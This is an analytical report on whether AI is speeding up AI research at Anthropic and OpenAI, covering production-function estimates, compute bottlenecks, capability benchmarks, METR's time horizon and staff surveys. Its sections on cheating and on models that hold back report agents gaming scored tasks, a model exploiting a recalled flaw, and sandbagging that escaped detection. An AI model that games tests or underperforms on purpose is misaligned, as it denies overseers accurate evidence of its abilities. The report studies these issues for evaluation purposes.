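The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much labour matters. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^a.

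Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that the exponent a is about 0.55. If labour became four times as effective, algorithmic progress would then be about 2.15 times as fast. Larger training runs, which supply a third of AI progress, would continue at their old pace, so AI progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double the overall pace, labour would have to become about 5.3 times as effective. Kwa gives a figure of 3.5 using the same exponent, but that is for doubling the pace of R&D and leaves out the contribution of larger training runs.

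These results are very sensitive to the exponent. Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, a 3.7-fold gain in labour would double overall progress, whereas at 0.3 it would take a 21-fold gain. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling progress would require even more, about ten times the uplift it observed, and its staff had reported roughly a fourfold gain. Redwood Research doubted this estimate and asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

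A 12-fold gain in labour and a 2-fold gain in progress can therefore both be true. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's pace of progress at nearly double its earlier rate. If experiment compute is held constant and the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to the power a, a 12-fold gain in labour doubles the pace when a is about 0.28.

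This exponent is only illustrative, because it assumes that both figures are right and that labour explains the whole change. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, the same figures give an exponent of 0.37. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and if the true gain in labour was smaller, the exponent would be larger. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, and a third of progress still coming from larger training runs, a real 12-fold gain in labour would have made progress almost three times as fast.

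The meaning of "12 times" also matters, because the labour term in Redwood Research's formula measures what it calls serial labour acceleration. A company has a fourfold gain if it would be equally happy for its staff to lose their AI tools but do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Quadrupling the staff would be worth much less, partly because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI tends to produce a larger number than serial labour acceleration, since people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand.

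### Whether compute limits research

The production function above also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is exactly 1. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, for example through better-designed small experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits research output.

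The difference is large for a 12-fold gain in labour. The figures below assume that compute stays fixed and that the two inputs start with equal weight:

| Elasticity | Relationship | Research output with 12 times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | In between | 3.5 | No limit |
| 2 | Substitutes | 5.0 | No limit |

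*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of compute need not stop an intelligence explosion.

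A second calculation allowed for the growing size of leading models. An experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger, so researchers may need larger experiments each year to learn the same amount. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

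Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both estimates, especially the second. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which indicates complements. Both later co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

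The newest evidence is METR's finding, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that it saw no sign of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, whether in experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms. METR had access to internal records that Whitfill and Wu could only guess at. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, it was not confident in the result, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding is a reason to doubt that compute is about to stop progress at Anthropic, but the elasticity can't be inferred from it because Anthropic's compute was growing at the same time.

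AI labour also uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That share may have been tiny at first, but a chip that is running an agent can't be used for experiments. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore can't multiply its AI researchers without reducing the compute it has for experiments.

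### When the feedback loop speeds up or dies out

The calculations so far treat a gain in labour as a single event, but each gain also helps to produce the next one. Diminishing returns work against this feedback loop, because each further improvement takes more effort once the easy ones have been made. For instance, researchers can remove duplicated text from the training data only once.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with no shortage of experiments, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next ones take:

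| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 17 months | Progress slows |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | The pace stays constant |
| 1.25 | 10 months | 9 months | Progress keeps accelerating |

The loop sustains itself when r is above 1, because each round of research yields more than enough progress to drive the next. It dies out if r is below 1, although AI still progresses faster than it otherwise would. Even a self-sustaining loop can be slow, since at r = 1.25 the pace of progress takes almost four years to double.

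Limited compute can also break the feedback loop. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour and experiment compute are complements, adding AI researchers while compute stays fixed eventually stops helping. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a human staff of constant size could cause one without AI researchers. They consider this fairly implausible.

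Tadepalli estimates r from two growth rates. The efficiency of AI on a fixed set of tasks has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of their logarithms gives an r of 1.07, barely above the break-even point, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do must also shrink quickly, because running more copies of a system doesn't help with tasks it cannot do. Tadepalli estimates that the share shrinks fast enough, with a return of 3.45 against the same break-even point of 1, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

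The estimate for human-only tasks rests on the questionable assumption that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. Choosing a research direction, for example, may take a good scientist only an afternoon and still be among the last things AI learns to do well. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it probably overstates how easily an explosion could happen.

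Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious result using a different method. They multiply three quantities: the algorithmic progress that research effort yields, the capability that algorithmic progress yields, and the extra research effort that greater capability makes possible. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. With their figures for the first two quantities, this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

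They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point by comparing the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with the 16 points that models improved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They think fourfold is very likely too high, and it measures labour instead of total research effort. Converting labour to total research effort with an exponent of 0.55 would lower the 9% to about 5%.

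However, the 15% is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly increase. With that figure, their formula gives a break-even point of about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. They also expect the gain per point to be rising. The two papers are compatible with a loop just below or just above the point where it sustains itself, and the data are not yet enough to tell which.

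A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. For example, if the code that runs a model on its chips achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, however fast it finds improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI is better at some parts of model training than others.

### Which threshold each model favours

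Amdahl's law gives some support to a substitution test, because the last few tasks left to humans greatly limit the speed-up. If AI does 90% of the work, the whole project can go at most 10 times faster. At 99% the limit is 100 times, and it disappears only when no human work is left. But the limit is already 5 times at 80%, so a company that waited for full substitution could miss a large acceleration before then.

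An acceleration test is a better guide to danger from speed than a test of whether AI can replace the research staff. If compute and labour are strong complements, replacing the staff changes the pace of progress little, because the same supply of chips limits the AI researchers. If the two are substitutes, or something in between, progress speeds up gradually, and its pace may double long before AI can replace the last researcher.

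The feedback models are a reason to test whether acceleration will continue, which only the final condition of Anthropic's acceleration test addresses. They are also a reason not to rely on substitution. In Tadepalli's model, progress can explode even though the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so a company could go through the entire explosion without meeting a strict substitution test.

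Redwood Research's formula shows how an AI company can meet the substitution test but not the acceleration test. Suppose the company's models become able to do exactly what its research staff does, at similar cost, and it keeps the staff. Its research labour doubles, but with the same experiment compute its overall progress is only about 1.3 times as fast, well short of the acceleration test. The company could add more labour by running more copies of the models if it had enough chips.

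Suppose instead that the models make the staff six times as productive but cannot replace them, because people still have to choose the experiments. Progress is then about 2.1 times as fast. The company meets the numerical part of the acceleration test but fails the substitution test.

Even an acceleration test can miss part of the danger if it counts only the speedup from AI. Kwa considers a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Its total research effort would be about five times as large, but AI would account for only a factor of two, which by Kwa's estimate is just enough to reach Anthropic's threshold. Safety teams would still have to keep up with the results of the full fivefold increase.

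## Research tasks with human baselines, and why they stop deciding the question

The most direct way to find out whether a model could do a laboratory's research is to give it research tasks. Developers have mostly used such tests to show that a model was still safely below a threshold. Many of the tests can no longer show this for the newest models, which score too high, but a high score does not show that a model has reached a threshold either.

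### How a test rules a threshold out

Testers choose tasks that any system able to automate research should be able to do, obtain a human baseline, try to get the model's best performance, and set a cut-off score. If the model scores below the cut-off, they conclude that it cannot be near the threshold. If it scores above, they need other evidence.

A fail is much stronger evidence than a pass because the tasks are far narrower than the job. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model could automate a laboratory's research. Suppose also that 99% of models with that ability would pass their test, but so would 90% of models without it. If the new model fails, the chance drops from 20% to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 22%. If only 5% of models without the ability could pass, a pass would raise the chance to 83%. A test that so few of them pass becomes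 very hard to build as models get better at separate pieces of research.

A failure is informative only if a capable model almost never fails. If one capable model in ten failed because of poor tools, a failure in the first case would leave the chance at 20%. Tools can make a large difference. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with a different one.

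### RE-Bench and the time allowed

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, is still the clearest example of the method. In one of its seven tasks, participants speed up a kernel, a small program that runs a calculation on a graphics chip. In another, they repair a language model whose table for turning words into numbers has been scrambled. In a third, they use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. Each task comes with a poor but working solution, which scores 0, and METR's own strong solution, which scores 1.

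METR's experts worked for up to eight hours per attempt. They made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat METR's solution in 24%, so the tasks were neither trivial nor impossible for them.

METR then compared people and AI agents given the same total time. An agent can easily start again, so METR let agents divide their time among several attempts and counted the best one. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

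The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, who needed much of the first two hours to understand the problem. But the experts gained more from extra time. A developer that tested only at two hours would have concluded that the models of 2024 had overtaken human researchers, while a test at 32 hours would have shown them far behind.

Models have since passed the human reference. Google DeepMind's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the model an average RE-Bench score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Google DeepMind still placed the model below its alert threshold for AI R&D, which is defensible because beating a reference solution on seven short, well-defined problems falls far short of replacing a team.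 But RE-Bench can no longer be used to argue that a model lacks the experts' skills on this kind of task.

Newer benchmarks come closer to everyday research. *ARE-bench* (2026), for example, tests agents in researchers' real working sessions and file systems.

### The tests developers run

Anthropic translated the cut-offs for its own research tasks into human effort. Its specialists estimated, for example, that a skilled person would need about 40 hours to make a certain kernel 300 times faster. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the model made the kernel 190 times faster with Anthropic's usual scaffolding and 427 times faster with different scaffolding, so whether it passed the 300-fold cut-off depended on the scaffolding. A second set of tasks had a cut-off of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604 in November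 2025. Once Mythos Preview had beaten nearly all the human results, the tasks could no longer be used as evidence that a model was too weak.

OpenAI retired two older tests at about the same stage. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that models were beginning to saturate one of them, Monorepo-Bench, and that the other contained some problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. Unsolvable problems are especially harmful in a test meant to rule out a danger, because every model fails them and the failures look reassuring.

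The replacements date from July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI used the same five tests for GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November:

| Test | What the model does | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Experienced researchers, who took hours to days per bug |
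| KernelGen 1P | Writes a fast kernel for OpenAI's own chips | The speed of an existing kernel |
| NanoGPT | Shortens the training of a small language model on one chip | The best human solution, which scores 72.38% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves a partly trained model in five hours | The version of that model that its developer had finished training |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solves 72 problems from machine learning competitions | A set of strong solutions generated with extra computing time |

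GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI placed this below its indicative threshold for High, so the threshold must be at least 33 bugs. With so few bugs, the 95% interval around Astra's score is about 63% to 88%, and one or two lucky guesses could put a model above the threshold. The test is still one of the most relevant because the bugs held up real projects. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, since it requires searching through a lot of information but not building anything new.

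The NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the model removes. The best human solution removes 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. A score of 80% would make it five times as fast, and 90% ten times, so when scores are already high, a small increase means much faster training. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but warned that success on one chip does not show that a model could design and carry out a full-size training run.

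Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, called GPT-6.2 Astra's NanoGPT result a huge jump and a sign of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful at a task. He found the five tests good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model, though he did not think they gave a great picture by themselves.

OpenAI's High threshold refers to a mid-career research engineer, but only two of its five tests, debugging and NanoGPT, have a direct human reference. In MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI ranks a model's solutions against ones generated by giving a system more computing time. The test can therefore still compare models after they outperform most people, but its result no longer shows how a model compares with a researcher.

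### Cheating and leaked answers

All of these tasks are scored automatically, or nearly so, which makes them easy to repeat. But this requirement excludes much of research, such as deciding whether a question is worth answering. Automatic scoring also creates an incentive to raise the score without doing the task well. OpenAI has to check whether a model has faked its kernel timings or trained on the test answers, and it gives a score of zero for cheating in PostTrainBench Lite.

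In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe three projects in which agents worked on AI safety problems. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated brazenly, but it was hard to predict when they would. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. Even agents that didn't cheat often raised the score while missing the point of the task.

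Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's problems or answers during training. OpenAI found a case in a cybersecurity test in which models have to exploit known flaws in a browser's code. GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The test itself can also leak information about the answers. In a biology test with one correct answer among five, some earlier versions of Astra inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that only one was correct.

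Cheating and contamination both make a model look more capable than it is. When a test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, this is the less dangerous error because it leads to unnecessary caution. But it is a serious problem if someone wants to use a high score as proof that the model has met the threshold.

### Models that hold back

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, has the opposite effect, because it makes a dangerous model look safe. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests without being caught, the model went undetected. OpenAI also found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. These results show that the model can underperform when told to, but OpenAI did not report that it had done so without being told.

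For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objected that the check relied on Opus revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag repeatedly without ever mentioning it. That assumption was reasonable in February 2026, but OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra make it less so now. Mowshowitz later suspected that Astra had sandbagged in biology tests, because it showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested and its scores had slipped slightly. An outside group found large improvements in the same field. Sandbagging is a plausible explanation, but ordinary variation between tests could produce the same pattern.

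Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, matters most on the few tests that models still fail, because only those tests can rule out a capability. It matters less when a model scores near the top, because the model has little ability left to hide.

### METR's time horizon

A benchmark with a fixed top score eventually saturates. METR's time horizon postpones this by expressing ability as a length of human work, which has no natural maximum. METR records how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and how often a model succeeds on each one. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

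probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls as t grows, and h is the time horizon, where the model succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore four hours, a quarter of h. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less time than a person would need.

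In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. It called the estimate extremely noisy because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. The suite has so few very long tasks that it can give little more than a lower limit for the stronger models that have followed. Applying the proposal to halt OpenAI's development at a two-month horizon would require tasks of roughly 350 working hours, more than ten times as long as the longest in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks.

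Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is the most detailed criticism of the measure. METR had itself listed ways its tasks were easier than real work. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely punish a single mistake, seldom require careful use of limited resources, and take place in settings that change little unless the model changes them. METR also rated each longer task for "messiness", using 16 such features. No model in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

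METR's original paper had already answered this objection, reporting that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, replied to critics in January 2026 that much of the criticism was a fair response to misreadings of it. He wrote that horizons differ enormously between fields and that the exact figure for any one model deserves little weight.

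OpenAI's records of real research work support both sides. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A 50% horizon on this work would be around two or three hours, far below the 14.5 hours that METR estimated for a model released eight months earlier. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the human times and used different models, but it suggests that Witkin is right about the level of the horizon. The trend looks more like METR's account. In March, the agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, less than the 35% they completed in October on tasks twice as long.

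Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, which a single horizon does not show. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

### Who sets the human times

Witkin's other main complaint is that the human sample is far too small and biased to represent software engineers in general. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original time-horizon study took 97 of its 170 tasks from HCAST and based their human times on 286 successful attempts, or about three per task.

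The frameworks' AI R&D thresholds refer to a company's own researchers, who are unusually skilled and know its code, so a representative engineer is not the right comparison. In METR's paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a few of METR's own software problems. If that ratio applied everywhere, a horizon of 14.5 hours for an outsider would be between about 50 minutes and three hours for an insider.

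METR paid its engineers $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly. The bonuses weaken this objection. On top of hourly pay, each engineer who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest also received the full rate multiplied by that average. At $100 an hour, on a task with a four-hour average, someone who finished first in three hours would earn $900, and someone who took six hours would earn $800. But an engineer with no hope of finishing first could still earn more by working slowly. Counting only successful attempts probably makes the measured times shorter, because people who would have needed longest may have given up.

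If everybody took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be overstated by a factor of two, but the doubling time would stay the same. Slow or unmotivated people are therefore a much bigger problem for a threshold set at a fixed horizon than for a forecast based on the trend.

Contamination could also distort the trend. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's study to the published list, and found public solutions for 11 families and public task descriptions for another 10. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions, memorisation explains some of the apparent growth in their time horizons.

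### Finding a fix and choosing a project

Two studies from August 2026 show how much the result of comparing AI with human researchers depends on whether the work has a score. Both came from Anthropic's fellows programme and concerned AI safety research, where progress is often hard to measure.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on small open models, and used the scores to improve their next attempt. The agents had to reduce the failure without making the model less capable. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, while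 the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

The agents' best methods also worked on safety tests that the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the gains were not limited to one benchmark. The human comparison is less convincing. The agents could try an idea, see the score and try again, and the study compared their best ideas with the average human one. Researchers with the same chance to experiment would probably have closed more than 20% of the gap. The result is still impressive for a company that can run the agents cheaply.

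In the second study, models judged which of two research proposals was better, with no experiment to settle the matter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

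The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%. Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from the 50% that guessing would produce, because the uncertainty is about ten points either way. Its agreement rose to 69% when the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how closely each one answered it.

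The human standard is also weak. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only about 53% of the time. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a technique would work, and sometimes one of them had misread the proposal. The 77% measures agreement among experts, and nobody ran the projects to see which proposals were better. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers and the model might both have done better with more time and information.

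Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on TASTE, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models, but the results give no sign that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get better at other work.

A larger test could reduce the statistical uncertainty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals taken from papers submitted to a leading conference, with reviewers' ratings of their soundness. These ratings are still opinions, and a proposal can be sound without being interesting.

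Skill at finding a fix when there is a score to improve is more relevant to Anthropic's acceleration test, while skill at choosing projects is more relevant to its substitution test. TASTE is one of the few tests on which even the best model tested did worse than researchers.

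## Evidence from inside the company: staff reports, usage records and automation indices

A company can ask the researchers who use a model every day what they think of it, and it can count what the model does for them. Developers have relied more on this evidence as their tests have saturated. It covers real research, including the vague and unscored parts that tests leave out. But it rarely includes a comparison with the same work done without AI.

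### Surveys in Anthropic's system cards

For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card of November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding agent, Claude Code. None thought the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. The median productivity gain they reported from using it was twofold, and the mean was more than threefold. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, relayed the objection that such results do very little to rule out an imminent acceleration.

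The gap between the median and the mean indicates that a few people gave very high answers. For example, if sixteen of the employees had answered 2 and the other two 12, the median would be 2 and the mean 3.1. A company's overall gain could depend heavily on whether the few high answers were accurate.

In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. None thought that better scaffolding could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The gains they reported ranged from 1.3-fold to eightfold, with a median of twofold and a mean of 2.5-fold.

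METR (2026) concluded that this survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample, their unanimous "no" would be compatible with about 17% of all staff thinking "yes". Asking about full replacement also doesn't distinguish a model that can do a fifth of the job from one that can do nearly all of it.

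Anthropic surveyed heavy users of Opus 4.5. They know the model's failures best, which makes them more credible when they say it cannot replace a researcher. But they probably use it heavily because it helps them more than it helps their colleagues, so the gains they report are likely to exceed the company average.

Reported productivity gains have risen quickly. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes a broader survey from August 2025, in which staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. By October 2026, according to The Indian Express, the reported gain was about 12-fold, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

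| Date | Who answered | Model | Reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude models of the time | 1.5 times |
| November 2025 | 18 employees, mostly heavy users | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 employees | Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| April 2026 | Technical staff | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
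| Mid-2026 | Staff | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Staff who voted in Slack polls | Most capable internal model | About 12 times |

Anthropic changed both the questions and the groups it surveyed, so these figures do not form a proper trend, but they are still reasonable evidence that staff find each new model more useful than the last.

### The Slack polls of October 2026

The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Staff voted by clicking an emoji (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). According to Infobae, METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

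Staff can cast an emoji vote in a second, but to answer carefully they would have to work out how they would have spent the past month without AI. They can also see each other's votes on Slack, which may influence later voters. Even accurate answers would not necessarily show how much faster research is progressing, because a researcher who prepares experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run them on.

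METR also held about 15 interviews. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, but that staff now test far more ideas with AI. This account is more useful than a poll number because it describes a specific way AI could speed up research. But another interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of it came from AI. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

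METR, as quoted by thezvi, found the surveys and interviews consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This is weak support, because answers this rough would also fit a much smaller or larger effect.

OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In November, it reported that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 101.

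If a team of 60 people with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person worth about 1.7 people. This is far below 12, although the companies and models differ. The trade is hypothetical, and the respondents may have been reluctant to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. Still, they had to weigh AI against colleagues they value, so their answers are probably a better guide than the Slack polls to what AI adds to a team.

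### What happened when METR timed developers

METR had tested such self-reports in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how the developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. For each task, METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported the time spent.

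Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

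The slowdown is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more relevant to current surveys. If respondents overestimated their gains by a factor of 1.5, a reported twofold gain would be only 1.3-fold, but a reported 12-fold gain would still be eightfold. The error could be larger with today's agents, because people now delegate work that they have never timed themselves doing.

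METR then began a longer replication, which was under way by its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In February 2026, METR reported that returning developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The slowdown had probably ended for the returning group, but both intervals include no change.

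METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks from four hours to one and does not speed up the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI does not speed up, the trial will show no gain. This bias is likely to grow as AI becomes more useful.

### Faster work and more valuable work

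Because the trial had become hard to run, METR also returned to surveys, with more careful questions that separated speed from value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question.

METR had expected AI to increase the speed of people's work more than its value. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of thirty has worked three times as fast, but the gain is worth little if they would never have made the chart without AI. Anthropic's Slack polls did not distinguish between speed and value.

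Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI around the time of the first estimate. The results do not contradict each other because the groups were different, but the March 2025 figure is somewhat doubtful because respondents were recalling it a year later.

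METR excluded only 3% of respondents for anomalous answers, so people were fairly consistent, but they could still have overestimated every gain by the same amount. METR's staff gave lower estimates than other respondents, possibly because knowing the results of the trial made them more cautious. If so, the other estimates are probably too high.

### How much the agents work

Usage records avoid self-deception because a computer logs how long each agent runs. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by one agent, so a researcher who runs four agents for eight hours uses four agent-workdays. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday dates from mid-August 2026. As recently as June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

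OpenAI later reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of its researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices outside customers pay, compared with about $600 in mid-August.

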